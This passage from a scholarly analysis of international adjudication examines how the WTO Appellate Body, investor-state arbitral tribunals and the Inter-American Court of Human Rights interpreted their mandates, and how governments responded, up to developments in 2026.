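| A | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 100 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 100 | 115 | −15 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 300 | 0 | 15 |

Without zeroing, sale C cancels out the other two, the dumping margin is zero, and the importing government cannot impose a duty. With zeroing, officials find 15 of dumping on exports worth 300, a margin of 5 per cent. For a normal value *v* and export prices *p* on sales of equal quantity, the margins are

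$$\text{without zeroing: } \frac{\max\left(0,\ \sum_i (v-p_i)\right)}{\sum_i p_i} \qquad \text{with zeroing: } \frac{\sum_i \max(0,\ v-p_i)}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Zeroing can raise the margin but never lower it. Its defenders argue that the high price of sale C does not help a domestic producer who lost a customer to sale A.

The WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement does not mention zeroing. It requires officials to compare the average normal value with the average export price, or to compare individual sales with each other. If an exporter's prices differ greatly between buyers, regions or periods, officials may instead compare the average normal value with individual export prices. This exception is meant to catch dumping aimed at particular customers.

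### The rulings against zeroing

In India's 2001 case over bed linen, the Appellate Body relied on the rule that averages must cover "all comparable export transactions". The European Communities had calculated a margin for each type of bed linen and set the negative ones to zero, so they did not fully count some prices. In 2004 the Appellate Body applied the same reasoning to American duties on Canadian softwood lumber.

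American officials then recalculated the lumber duties by comparing individual sales, but they kept using zeroing. A panel accepted this in April 2006, partly because the phrase "all comparable export transactions" does not apply to that method. In August the Appellate Body reversed the panel. It held that the words "export prices" implied that all the comparisons must count, and that it would be "illogical" for the two methods to give systematically different results.

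The bed linen ruling rests firmly on the word "all." The 2006 ruling has a weaker basis, because the judges found the same prohibition where the phrase was missing. Their practical reason was that officials could otherwise have escaped the ban by switching methods. But arithmetic supports the American side on the exceptional method. If every difference counts in full, comparing the average normal value with each export price and adding up the results gives the same total as comparing the two averages, which is zero in the example. A complete ban on zeroing would therefore leave the exceptional method with little use, and under the principle of effectiveness, interpreters should avoid such readings.

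The Anti-Dumping Agreement also has a special rule of deference. When a provision has more than one permissible interpretation, panels must accept a national authority's decision based on any of them. The United States argued that its reading was at least permissible, and it is hard to dismiss that reading as unreasonable when some panels had adopted it. This is the best argument that the zeroing rulings expanded the Appellate Body's mandate. If the text was ambiguous, the parties had left the choice of interpretation to national authorities, and the Appellate Body took that choice from them. However, the Appellate Body also decided whether the text was ambiguous.

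### Cogent reasons

Some panels resisted the earlier reports on zeroing, and one declined to follow them in a dispute over stainless steel from Mexico. The Appellate Body reversed that panel in April 2008 and announced that adjudicators must answer the same legal question in the same way in later cases, "absent cogent reasons". It inferred this general rule from the Dispute Settlement Understanding, which describes the system as a source of "security and predictability" in trade.

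The Appellate Body had taken a more modest position in 1996. It wrote that governments which adopted a panel report under the old trade regime had not intended to interpret the treaty definitively, and that only the WTO's members had the authority to adopt definitive interpretations. The members have never used that power.

Precedent holds a government to interpretations from disputes it took no part in, unless it can persuade a later panel that there are cogent reasons to abandon them. USTR objects that the phrase "cogent reasons" appears in no WTO agreement. It also argues that precedent discourages negotiation, because governments can litigate for terms they failed to negotiate.

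Defenders of the Appellate Body say the change was smaller. International law has no doctrine of binding precedent, but international courts usually follow their own earlier reasoning for consistency. Even the United States accepts that a panel may follow an earlier report it finds persuasive. James Bacchus, a former member of the Appellate Body, and the trade lawyer Simon Lester argue that the 2008 formula only restated what the Appellate Body had already expected of panels.

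The formula may have mattered less in practice than the prospect of an appeal. A panel that allowed zeroing could expect the Appellate Body to reverse its decision, whether or not precedent formally bound the panel. In 2011 a panel in a dispute over Brazilian orange juice remarked that the reports against zeroing "read loud and clear".

### Public bodies, outside briefs and late judgments

WTO rules restrict subsidies from "a government or any public body" but do not define a public body. The definition matters most for state-owned companies, especially in China. One panel decided that the term covers any entity a government controls. In March 2011 the Appellate Body adopted a narrower definition, requiring an entity to possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority. USTR complains that this practically merges "public body" with "government" and lets many state-owned companies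 escape the rules. Hart and Murrill apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation and show how reasonable interpreters could reach either result. Both definitions fill a gap, so an adjudicator can seriously harm a government's interests without expanding its own mandate.

The Appellate Body also claimed a power that the United States supported. In 1998, in a dispute over shrimp fishing and sea turtles, it held that panels could accept unsolicited briefs from environmental groups and other outsiders, although the rules do not mention such briefs. It later claimed the same power for itself. In 2000, it published instructions for outsiders who wanted to file briefs in a case about asbestos. Most governments that spoke at a special meeting objected, while the United States defended the practice. The Appellate Body kept the power but turned down every application in that case.

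The American complaint about deadlines has the clearest basis in the text. Appeals should generally take 60 days, and "in no case" more than 90. Until 2011 the Appellate Body mostly met this limit or got the parties' agreement to exceed it. It then began notifying them that it would be late without seeking their agreement, and some appeals took more than a year. It blamed the complexity of the cases and a shortage of staff. These may be good reasons, but the rule makes no exception for them. USTR suspects that the extra time encouraged judges to write about questions they did not need to decide.

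The Appellate Body let its members finish pending appeals after their terms expired, under Rule 15 of its own working procedures. The Dispute Settlement Understanding does not address this, whereas the statute of the International Court of Justice expressly allows its judges to do so. The United States argued that only governments could extend a judge's service. It objected even when it won, as in a May 2018 case about European subsidies to Airbus. The US Trade Representative also saw a conflict of interest, because former members received fees for as long as their appeals lasted.

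### The charge of overreach and the replies

USTR's broadest objection is that rules "imposed by three individuals sitting in Geneva" without the consent of Congress lack democratic legitimacy. USTR also reports that, by some counts, up to about 90 per cent of the disputes pursued against the United States led to a finding against it. That figure proves little, because complainants win most WTO cases, and Staiger showed that this is not proof of bias.

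A reply in IELP Blog's *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020) called the report "sophomoric" and argued that the United States was the one chronically breaking WTO rules, pointing out that it had lost far more cases than any other country. This is not conclusive either, because the United States has also faced more cases than any other country.

A better defence is that the texts were ambiguous and governments gave the Appellate Body little guidance. When they did provide some, the United States did not always want the judges to use it. In 2001 ministers from all WTO members decided that a "reasonable interval" between publishing a product regulation and enforcing it normally means at least six months. In a 2012 case about an American ban on clove cigarettes, the Appellate Body relied on this decision as a later agreement between the parties, which the Vienna Convention requires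 an interpreter to take into account. The United States objected that the ministers had not followed the formal procedure for authoritative interpretations.

The United States had itself asked for some of the gap-filling. Under WTO rules, officials must measure certain subsidies against market conditions in the country that provides them. In an earlier dispute over Canadian lumber, the United States wanted to use other prices where the government dominated the home market. The Appellate Body allowed this in 2004, when private prices in that market were distorted. Hart and Murrill note that this solution did not come from the text and that the United States was the first to argue for it. American officials later criticised the conditions that the Appellate Body attached.

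Most other governments accepted the rulings, including some they had lost, although several shared American worries about particular cases. Their acceptance shows that the Appellate Body had authority, but not that it read the agreements correctly, since many governments gained from its interpretations. USTR's list also mixes different kinds of misconduct. The late judgments broke a clear rule but gave the judges no control over any new subject, while the zeroing rulings, combined with precedent, let them restrict how every member calculated its duties.

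### How one government emptied the bench

The Dispute Settlement Body appoints judges by consensus, so one objection blocks an appointment. The Obama administration began to use this power. In 2011 it declined to support a second term for Hillman, an American. In 2014 it opposed James Gathii, Kenya's candidate.

In May 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the Appellate Body, and openly cited the content of opinions in cases he had heard. It complained of "abstract discussions" that did nothing to resolve the disputes. One opinion it often criticised came that April, in a dispute between Panama and Argentina over financial services. The Appellate Body had overturned the finding on which Panama's discrimination claim depended, which was enough to decide the case, but it went on to interpret the WTO's services agreement. The Appellate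 Body's defenders reply that the Dispute Settlement Understanding requires it to address every issue the parties raise on appeal, and Panama had raised these issues.

All the living former members of the Appellate Body wrote to defend its work, arguing that a government's disagreement with a ruling does not show that the judges exceeded their mandate. Governments filled Chang's seat before President Obama left office. The Trump administration then blocked every appointment as terms expired. The vacancies made the procedural problems harder to solve, because fewer judges were left to handle appeals and departing members were harder to replace. From 11 December 2019, the Appellate Body had fewer than the three members it needed to hear a case. The Biden administration continued the veto and linked any change to talks on reform.

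### Appeals that nobody can hear

WTO members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. Since no one can hear the appeal, a government that loses can block the report by appealing it. Lawyers call this an appeal "into the void", and it restores much of the veto that losing governments had before 1995. Saudi Arabia and the United States both filed such appeals in 2020.

In February 2026 the United States appealed a panel ruling in China's favour on tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, its 2022 climate and energy law. Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that on 24 February the United States also blocked a proposal to fill the body's vacancies for the 95th time. Supporters of the Appellate Body have also avoided rulings by appealing to it while it cannot hear cases. The European Union and Indonesia both appealed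 a ruling on European steel duties in November 2025, although the EU said it had repeatedly asked Indonesia to agree to a substitute procedure.

At the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, ministers spent a day discussing reform without a meaningful outcome, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). Governments had promised in 2022 to restore a working dispute system by the end of 2024 but missed that deadline. *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* (Lari-Williams, 2026) calls dispute settlement a "footnote" on the conference's agenda.

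The United States blocked the proposal to fill the Appellate Body's seats for the 98th time on 23 June, when Colombia presented it on behalf of 130 members. According to *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (Kanth, 2026), American officials said repeating the proposal did nothing for reform, and Colombia replied that reform talks did not excuse members from filling the seats. The chair of the Dispute Settlement Body opened a new round of discussions straight after the meeting.

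By 24 November the proposal had 132 sponsors, and the United States blocked it for the 102nd time, citing 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 of rulings that it said had created new rights or obligations. At the same meeting, Brazil requested a panel on additional American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). The United States refused this first request and cannot block a second, but if it loses before the panel it can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

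### The substitute appeal arrangement

In 2020 the EU and other members created the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, or MPIA. They based it on Article 25 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, which lets the parties to a dispute choose arbitration. Participants promise in advance to use it for appeals among themselves and draw arbitrators at random from a pool of ten. *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (Pauwelyn, 2023) described its innovations after the first award. Some of the MPIA's rules address American complaints. Arbitrators may address only the issues necessary to resolve the dispute, and need the parties' agreement to take longer than 90 days.

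Britain joined the MPIA in 2025 because it saw "no immediate prospect" of a solution to the deadlock, according to a government trade strategy quoted in IELP Blog's *The UK Joins the MPIA* (2025). Ministers welcomed Barbados, Liechtenstein and Moldova in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026), issued during the Yaoundé conference. Cambodia's entry in September brought the total to 62 members with 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). That total counts the EU and each of its 27 member states separately. China and Japan take part, but the United States, India and Indonesia do not.

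In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) expect the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years and hope the MPIA will eventually cover all WTO members. For now, a government that does not want binding appeals can stay out, so the MPIA cannot restore compulsory jurisdiction.

### Authority that has to be renewed

Under the appointments rule, the joint-decision trap worked against the Appellate Body. Disagreement among WTO members left its rulings in force, but it also left vacant seats unfilled. The United States only had to block new appointments and wait for the sitting judges' terms to end.

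Unanimous appointment does not always make a court this vulnerable. EU governments also appoint the judges of the European Court of Justice by common accord, for renewable six-year terms. In practice each government chooses one judge and the others accept the choice. A judge stays in office until a successor arrives, so a government that blocked a replacement would only prolong the sitting judge's service. Rule 15, which the Appellate Body's judges had written themselves, gave them similar protection only for pending cases.

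The prospect of losing their seats does not seem to have restrained the judges much. The delays grew worse after the United States declined to support Hillman in 2011, and the opinion on Argentina's financial services came five years later. The warning may have been too vague, because American officials reportedly said only that Hillman's reappointment did not fit the administration's plans for the institution. The judges may also have moderated other rulings in ways that are hard to detect.

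The veto also left the zeroing reports in place for later panels to cite, and it ended appeals for every member, including those that had no complaint about the judges. The United States lost a way to make its own victories final. A government can block an appointment without showing that judges exceeded their mandate, so it can use the veto because it objects to judicial lawmaking or simply because it does not want to lose cases. The American appeal of February 2026 makes it harder to tell which motive keeps the seats empty.

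## Control by the parties: investment tribunals and the states that answered them

The United States stopped the WTO Appellate Body by leaving its seats empty. Governments cannot do this to investment tribunals, because each tribunal is formed for a single dispute and dissolves when the case ends. Some tribunals have nevertheless read investment treaties more broadly than the governments that signed them expected. Governments have responded in ways ranging from issuing a one-page note to leaving the treaty.

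### How investor-state arbitration works

In an investment treaty, usually between two countries, each government promises to protect the other's investors. It typically agrees not to take their property without compensation and to give them "fair and equitable treatment". Nearly all of these treaties let a foreign investor bring a claim directly against the government, a procedure called investor-state arbitration. *The Legitimacy Crisis and the Empirical Turn* counts more than 3,500 signed treaties and 1,126 cases by January 2020. The first case under such a treaty dates from 1987, yet the number of cases was already almost double the WTO's.

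The investor appoints one arbitrator and the state another. The two sides or an outside institution then choose a third, who presides. Many cases go through the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body created by a 1965 convention. The loser cannot appeal on the ground that the tribunal misread the treaty. An ICSID committee can annul an award only for a few serious defects, such as corruption or a manifest excess of powers.

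Courts in every country that has joined the ICSID Convention must enforce an ICSID award of money as if it were a final judgment of their own. If a government refuses to pay, investors may therefore pursue its property abroad. Colombia could ignore the Andean Tribunal's views on its alcohol rules at much less risk.

### Authority without a permanent court

A tribunal that dissolves after one case cannot accumulate power for itself, but later tribunals can adopt its interpretation. Tribunals rely heavily on earlier awards, though they have no duty to follow them. In *Power and Persuasion in Investment Treaty Interpretation* (2010), the legal scholar Anthea Roberts cites Ole Kristian Fauchald's study of ICSID awards, in which 94 per cent relied on case law and 74 per cent on academic writing. Only a handful relied on later agreements or practice of the states that made the treaty.

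The same people also appear in many cases. ESIL's *The Ethics and Empirics of Double Hatting* uses a database of 1,077 cases to examine lawyers who sit as arbitrators in some disputes while acting as counsel in others. Such a lawyer may help decide the meaning of a clause that matters to a client in another case. Arbitrators depend on the parties for their next appointment. Dissents do little to shape later law and occur in fewer than 15 per cent of cases, so Peinhardt and Miller (2026) examine whether some arbitrators write them to improve their chances of being appointed again.

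Arbitrators who want more work have a reason to welcome claims, but they also need states to appoint them or accept them as tribunal presidents. Demand from claimants is easier to observe than these incentives. Only investors start these cases, and their lawyers choose which treaty to invoke and which earlier awards to cite. The NUS Centre for International Law (2024) credits creative lawyers as well as tribunals with the field's growth, which has arguably gone well beyond what its architects envisaged.

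The lack of an appeal court favours persistent claimants. Suppose that each tribunal has a probability *p* of accepting a new argument, and that *n* tribunals decide independently. Then

$$\text{probability that at least one accepts} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

An argument that four tribunals in five would reject has a 67 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The winning investor keeps the award, and the next claimant can cite it. But the next state can cite the decisions that rejected the argument, so the calculation better explains why bold readings appear than why they spread.

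### Borrowing a better procedure

A most-favoured-nation clause obliges a state to treat investors from its treaty partner at least as well as investors from any other country. If Spain promises Chileans fuller compensation than it promises Argentines, an Argentine investor can use the clause to claim the same. The tribunal in *Maffezini v Spain* had to decide whether an investor could also use the clause to get to arbitration sooner.

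Emilio Agustín Maffezini, an Argentine, had a dispute with Spain over his investment in a Spanish company. The 1991 treaty between Argentina and Spain required investors to negotiate for six months and then go to the local courts. They could go to arbitration if the courts had not decided within 18 months, or if the dispute continued after a decision. Maffezini did not go to the Spanish courts. Chile's treaty with Spain let investors go to arbitration after six months of negotiation, and he claimed the same right.

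The tribunal's decision of January 2000, published by ICSID, accepts that he would have lost without the most-favoured-nation clause. The tribunal then reasoned as follows:

1. Such a clause extends only to matters of the same kind as those the treaty covers.
2. Access to arbitration is a matter of that kind, because dispute settlement is "inextricably related" to the protection of investors. In 1956, arbitrators in a Greek claim against Britain had treated access to justice as part of the protection of traders.
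3. This clause covered "all matters subject to this Agreement", a phrase that the tribunal found in no other Spanish treaty it examined.
4. Spain usually preferred direct access to arbitration. Argentina had asked for a role for local courts, and had since abandoned that policy.

The tribunal added limits based on "public policy". An investor could not, for example, use the clause to avoid a requirement to exhaust local remedies or to replace one arbitration system with another. *Maffezini v. Spain*, a summary from the Canadian policy institute IISD, describes the case as the first use of the clause to broaden procedural rights.

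Five years later, in *Plama v Bulgaria*, a Cypriot company asked for much more. The 1987 treaty between Bulgaria and Cyprus allowed arbitration only over the amount of compensation for expropriation, but the company wanted to bring its whole dispute to ICSID by borrowing from Bulgaria's treaty with Finland. The tribunal refused, holding that a state's consent to arbitration must be clear and unambiguous and that a promise of equally good "treatment" did not meet that standard. Bulgaria and Cyprus had also tried and failed to renegotiate their dispute procedure in 1998, which they would not have needed to do if that promise already gave investors access to the procedures in other treaties.

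The *Plama* tribunal thought the reasoning in *Maffezini* would let investors pick and choose among a state's treaties. It had some sympathy for the result, because it regarded the 18-month rule as "nonsensical from a practical point of view". But it was puzzled by the public policy limits in *Maffezini* and asked the company's lawyer where they came from. The lawyer answered, "They just made it up," although the company was relying on *Maffezini*.

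Maffezini could have gone to arbitration anyway after 18 months in court, so the ruling changed when tribunals could hear such disputes, not which disputes they could hear. But the tribunal still removed a condition that it had described as an "obvious compromise" between the two governments. Granting the request in *Plama* would have been a much stronger form of mandate expansion, because it would have given arbitrators control over disputes that the treaty left to national courts.

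Another tribunal took that larger step in 2007, in a British company's claim against Russia over shares in the oil company Yukos. Swedish courts later held that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. They could review the award because the arbitration had its legal seat in Stockholm. A national court could not have reviewed an ICSID award in this way.

### Turning a broken contract into a broken treaty

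When a government breaks a contract with a foreign company, the company normally sues under the contract, in the court or tribunal the contract names. An umbrella clause is a treaty provision in which a state promises to honour its commitments to investors. Arbitrators disagree about whether the clause makes a breach of contract also a breach of the treaty.

The Swiss inspection company SGS brought this question to two tribunals within a few years. Pakistan had hired SGS to inspect goods before they were shipped there, and later ended the contract. According to IISD's *SGS v. Pakistan* (2018), SGS argued that the umbrella clause in the treaty between Switzerland and Pakistan turned its contract claims into treaty claims. Pakistan replied that the parties had already agreed to arbitrate contract disputes in Pakistan.

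The tribunal ruled for Pakistan on this point in August 2003. On SGS's reading, almost any broken promise by any public body could become a breach of international law, and investors could ignore the forum they had agreed to in the contract. The tribunal required clear evidence that the two states had intended such a large change, and found none. The Swiss government then wrote to ICSID to complain that the interpretation was too narrow and that nobody had asked for Switzerland's view.

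In January 2004 the tribunal in *SGS v Philippines* reached the opposite conclusion about a similar clause, under which each state "shall observe any obligation it has assumed" towards particular investments. It held that failing to pay under a contract could breach the clause. But the contract sent disputes to Philippine courts, so the tribunal suspended the case until those courts settled the amount owed. Alexandrov, an arbitration lawyer who compared the two rulings, treated the effect of the clause and the effect of the contract's dispute procedure as separate questions.

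The *Philippines* ruling potentially let investment tribunals decide many more disputes, but it had firmer support in the treaty text than *Maffezini* did. "Any obligation" naturally includes contractual obligations, and the *Pakistan* tribunal had to explain what else its clause could mean. The Swiss letter also suggests that at least one party wanted the broad reading. A tribunal can therefore misread a treaty by claiming too little authority as well as too much.

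### The parties interpret their own treaty

The least drastic response for governments is to state what their treaty means. Canada, Mexico and the United States did this under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which made interpretations by a commission of their trade ministers binding on tribunals.

Pope & Talbot, an American company with lumber mills in Canada, brought a claim under NAFTA, which promised "treatment in accordance with international law, including fair and equitable treatment". In April 2001 the tribunal held that this promise required fairness beyond the minimum that international law already guaranteed to foreigners. It found that Canadian officials had breached the promise in the way they reviewed the company's export quota.

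On 31 July 2001, before the tribunal had set damages, the ministers stated in a note that the clause required only the minimum standard of customary international law, which arises from the general practice of states. The tribunal objected that the treaty referred to "international law" without the word "customary". In its damages award of May 2002, it wrote that if it had to rule on the question, it would call the note an amendment rather than an interpretation. An amendment would have required ratification in all three countries. The tribunal did not have to rule on this, because it found that Canada had breached even the lower standard. It awarded the company less than half a million US dollars.

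Later NAFTA tribunals generally treated the note as binding, so the ministers had overridden a broad reading of their treaty, which WTO members have never done. They could reach the required unanimity because investors had brought claims against all three governments, and none wanted to keep the broad reading. As with the Barber protocol, those who benefited from the disputed reading had no vote.

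A state that wants to correct a tribunal's reading of a two-party treaty also needs only one other government's agreement, but that government may have little reason to agree if it has many investors abroad and faces few claims itself. In 2010, a tribunal hearing a case brought by the oil company Chevron broadly interpreted a clause in Ecuador's treaty with the United States. Ecuador asked the United States to confirm a narrower reading, but the United States did not answer. Ecuador then began a state-to-state arbitration, which most investment treaties allow, but the new tribunal dismissed the case in 2012 because silence did not amount to a dispute. In *State-to-State Investment Treaty Arbitration*, Roberts (2014) uses this and other cases to argue that states and tribunals share the authority to interpret treaties.

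Roberts argued in her 2010 article that states have two roles in this system. They are parties to the treaty, with an interest in what it means, and actual or potential respondents, with an interest in avoiding liability. She thought tribunals paid too much attention to the second role and so undervalued the parties' later agreements on the treaty's meaning. The Vienna Convention's rule on later agreements supports her view.

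The tribunals still have reason to be suspicious. Canada helped issue the NAFTA note while it was losing a case about the same clause, and a court would not normally let a defendant rewrite the law before judgment. The objection is much weaker for cases that begin after an interpretation, because the investor can read it before suing. It is also weaker when the investor's own government has agreed to the interpretation and has no liability to avoid.

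### Redrafted treaties

Governments that negotiate a new treaty can change its text without arguing that they are only interpreting it. *Backlash and State Strategies in International Investment Law* (Langford, Behn and Fauchald) describes how the United States revised its model treaty in 2004, after Canadian companies sued it under NAFTA. The new model was at least twice as long and narrowed many investor rights. Canada, Mexico, India and China adopted similar changes in some of their own treaties.

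Negotiators also responded to particular awards. A proposed footnote in a 2003 draft of a trade agreement for the Americas stated that the agreement's most-favoured-nation clause could not lead to a conclusion like the one in *Maffezini*. The 2014 agreement between Canada and the European Union excludes dispute procedures from its most-favoured-nation clause.

New treaty texts leave the old treaties in force, and arbitrators still have to apply the new ones. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *From a Backlash Against Investment Arbitration to a Backlash by Investment Arbitrators?* asks how arbitrators have received the reforms. A Canadian mining company's claim against Colombia gives reason to doubt that they will apply the reforms as states intended. The treaty had an exception for environmental measures, and Canada told the tribunal, with Colombia's agreement, that a state acting within the exception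 owed no compensation. In 2021 a majority of the arbitrators in the case, *Eco Oro v Colombia*, rejected that reading and held that compensation could still be due. Colombia avoided having to pay in 2024 only because the company failed to prove its loss.

### Leaving ICSID and ending treaties

Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela left the ICSID Convention between 2007 and 2012, after investors had brought many claims against them. Langford and colleagues judge the effect "more symbolic than material". The convention provides a procedure, but the investors' rights and the state's consent to arbitration are usually in separate treaties, many of which offer other procedures too. Investors had filed 31 of their 82 cases against the three states outside ICSID. Ecuador rejoined in 2021. Honduras gave notice of withdrawal in February 2024, while an American company was claiming more than ten billion dollars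 from it over a special economic zone. That case continued after the notice.

To withdraw its consent, a state has to end the treaties themselves. The count by Langford and colleagues for May 2017 shows how much the two kinds of exit differed:

| State | Left the ICSID Convention | Investment treaties ended | Still in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 2007 | 11 | 11 |
| Ecuador | 2010 | 22, including some it had only decided to end | 4 |
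| Venezuela | 2012 | 1 | 27 |
| India | Never a member | 8 | 66 |
| Indonesia | Remained a member | 21 | 27 |
| South Africa | Never a member | 9 | 14 |

Many treaties renew automatically, often for ten years, unless one party gives notice in time. They also contain survival clauses, which protect existing investments after the treaty ends, for an average of twelve and a half years in one study. If a treaty renewed in 2015 and a government decided to leave in 2016, it might have to wait until 2025 for the treaty to end, and investors who arrived before then might still be able to bring claims until 2037. Two governments that agree to end a treaty can try to cancel its survival clause too, though lawyers dispute whether this removes rights that investors already hold.

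In 2011 India lost a case to White Industries, an Australian mining company that had waited nine years for Indian courts to enforce a commercial award. The tribunal used the most-favoured-nation clause in India's treaty with Australia to apply a stronger promise of effective legal remedies from India's treaty with Kuwait. India responded with a new model treaty that omitted the clause and required investors to pursue local remedies for five years before arbitration. In 2016 it sent termination notices to dozens of treaty partners and asked others to sign joint interpretations. South Africa ended nine treaties although it had faced only one claim, by investors who objected to its affirmative action laws in mining.

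Some governments fought individual cases by other means. Almost three years into an arbitration over mining concessions, Bolivia opened criminal proceedings against the main shareholder of Quiborax, the company that had brought the case. A government committee had earlier recommended looking for flaws in the concessions as a defence strategy. The tribunal ordered Bolivia to suspend the criminal proceedings.

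### The European Union against the tribunals

The European Union used its own court against investment tribunals. In *Achmea* (2018), a case about a 22 million euro award to a Dutch insurer against Slovakia, the European Court of Justice held that member states could not agree to let each other's investors sue them before such tribunals. Its reason was that arbitrators might have to interpret EU law and could not refer questions about it to the Court. The Court was protecting its authority to interpret EU law from a rival, and the supremacy of EU law made the ruling binding on every national court in the Union. Twenty-three member states agreed in 2020 to end the investment treaties among themselves, together with the survival clauses that would have kept protecting existing investments.

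The Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement with about fifty parties, was harder to end. Many investors had used it to sue Spain over cuts to renewable energy subsidies. In *Komstroy* (2021), the Court said that the treaty's arbitration clause did not cover disputes between an investor from one member state and another member state. That case was between a Ukrainian company and Moldova, both outside the Union, so the Court announced the rule in a case where neither party had to comply with it, as it had done with supremacy in *Costa*.

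Most investment tribunals rejected this reasoning. They held that their authority came from the treaty, not EU law, and continued to rule against Spain. Courts inside the Union have generally followed the European Court, so investors have tried to collect in the United States, Britain and Australia. In June 2024 the Union gave notice that it was leaving the Energy Charter Treaty, and it ceased to be a party a year later. The treaty's survival clause protects existing investments for another twenty years, until 2045, although the Union and its members deny that the clause applies among themselves.

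### The United Nations talks and the position in 2026

Responding to thousands of treaties one at a time is slow, and since 2017 governments have discussed common reforms in a working group of the UN Commission on International Trade Law. In 2023 they adopted codes of conduct that limit double hatting, and in 2024 they approved in principle the statute of an advisory centre to help poorer states defend against claims. The EU also wants a permanent court with an appeal body. *The Legitimacy Crisis and the Empirical Turn* explains that the group's mandate covers how disputes are settled, not the substantive rules in existing treaties. The group can therefore change who interprets an umbrella clause but not the clause's wording.

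The basic design was still in place in 2026, when Peinhardt and Miller described a system of three-person panels that need not consider precedent. A permanent appeal body would make interpretations more consistent and could correct outliers such as the 2007 award against Russia. It would also have a continuing interest in its own authority, which no institution in the present system has.

### Did tribunals become more cautious?

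If arbitrators respond to criticism, governments might influence them without changing any treaty. Arbitrators might heed angry states because they want appointments and want the system to survive, or they might simply apply the law as they see it. In *Managing Backlash*, Langford and Behn (2018) used a database of cases to study a shift in outcomes during the years of criticism. They concluded that arbitrators are "conditionally reflexive", meaning that they respond to both negative and positive signals from states, especially from vocal, influential and developed ones.

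A change in the kinds of cases brought could produce the same pattern. Pelc's *What Explains the Low Success Rate of Investor-State Disputes?* analysed 742 disputes and found that most claims now concern regulation in democratic states, whereas earlier claims more often involved direct seizures by governments with a weak rule of law. It is harder to show that a regulation amounts to expropriation, so investors would win less often even if arbitrators had not changed. Pelc also found that the success rate of these regulatory claims had fallen steeply. That could mean that arbitrators grew more cautious, or that investors brought weaker claims in the hope of getting a settlement or discouraging new rules.

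If Langford and Behn are right, criticism by a powerful state may restrain tribunals more than a poorer state's withdrawal does. Langford and colleagues add that pressure can backfire, because arbitrators may defer less to a state whose tactics they consider abusive.

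## Conventionality control: the Inter-American Court and the states that withdrew

Investment tribunals mostly order governments to pay money. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights also orders states to reopen criminal cases and change their laws. Since 2006 it has held that national judges must test domestic law against the American Convention on Human Rights as the Court interprets it. This duty is called conventionality control, and the Court later extended it to all public authorities.

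Members of the Organization of American States (OAS) adopted the Convention in 1969. About twenty Latin American and Caribbean states accept the Court's jurisdiction, which is optional. Victims must first exhaust the remedies in their own country and then petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, a separate body in Washington that decides which cases to send to the Court. The states elect the seven judges by majority vote for six-year terms, renewable once. If a state ignores a judgment, the Court can do little more than report it to the OAS General Assembly.

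### What the Convention requires

Article 2 of the Convention requires states to adopt "such legislative or other measures as may be necessary" to give effect to its rights, in accordance with their constitutional processes. Articles 8 and 25 guarantee everyone a hearing before an independent tribunal and an effective remedy. Under Article 68, states agree to comply with judgments in cases to which they are parties. The Convention does not specify which national body must act when a statute violates it, and it does not make a judgment binding on states outside the case.

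The Court used to let each state choose which of its institutions would carry out a ruling. In February 2001 it held that Chile had violated freedom of expression by banning the film *The Last Temptation of Christ*, and Chile complied by amending its constitution. Dulitzky (2015) points out in *An Alternative Approach to the Conventionality Control Doctrine* that before 2006 the Court never required national judges to apply the Convention directly.

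### From amnesties to every public authority

The doctrine grew out of cases about amnesties. In *Conventionality Control*, Ferrer Mac-Gregor (2015) identifies *Barrios Altos v Peru* (2001) as the doctrine's clearest starting point. He was a judge of the Court and helped develop the doctrine in separate opinions.

In 1991 an army death squad killed fifteen people at a party in the Barrios Altos district of Lima. When a prosecution began in 1995, Peru's Congress passed an amnesty for soldiers and police. The judge in the case, Antonia Saquicuray, refused to apply it, partly because it violated the Convention. Congress then passed a second law that barred judges from reviewing the first. By the time the Court ruled in March 2001, President Alberto Fujimori had fled the country and an interim government had accepted responsibility. The Court held that states may not grant amnesty for grave violations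 such as torture, summary execution and forced disappearance, and that the two Peruvian laws had no legal effect. Six months later it added that its ruling applied to every case covered by those laws.

The Convention mentions amnesty only once, to give people sentenced to death the right to apply for it. The Court inferred the ban on amnesties for grave crimes from the rights to a hearing and a remedy. That inference is reasonable, since an amnesty can close a case before any judge examines it. Declaring a national statute void was a larger step, because Article 2 leaves it to states to change their own laws.

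In *Almonacid Arellano v Chile* (2006), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered the killing of a schoolteacher by Chilean police in 1973, five days after a military coup. Chilean courts had closed the case under the dictatorship's amnesty decree. Chile told the Court that such amnesties violate human rights law and that its higher courts had found ways around the decree since 1998. It had also paid the widow and her children about 98,000 US dollars.

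After finding Chile in breach, the Court reasoned that ratifying the Convention binds a state's judges as part of the state, so they must prevent laws contrary to the Convention from defeating its purpose. The Court held that judges must exercise "a sort of 'conventionality control'" and follow its interpretations, because it is the Convention's ultimate interpreter.

The argument leaves out a step, because a judge can belong to a state bound by a treaty and still lack the power under the national constitution to set a statute aside. The state can meet its obligation through parliament or a constitutional court instead.

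Later rulings widened the duty:

- In *Dismissed Congressional Employees v Peru*, two months after *Almonacid*, the Court held that judges must exercise the control on their own motion, even if no party asks for it. It added that they do so within their own powers and procedural rules.
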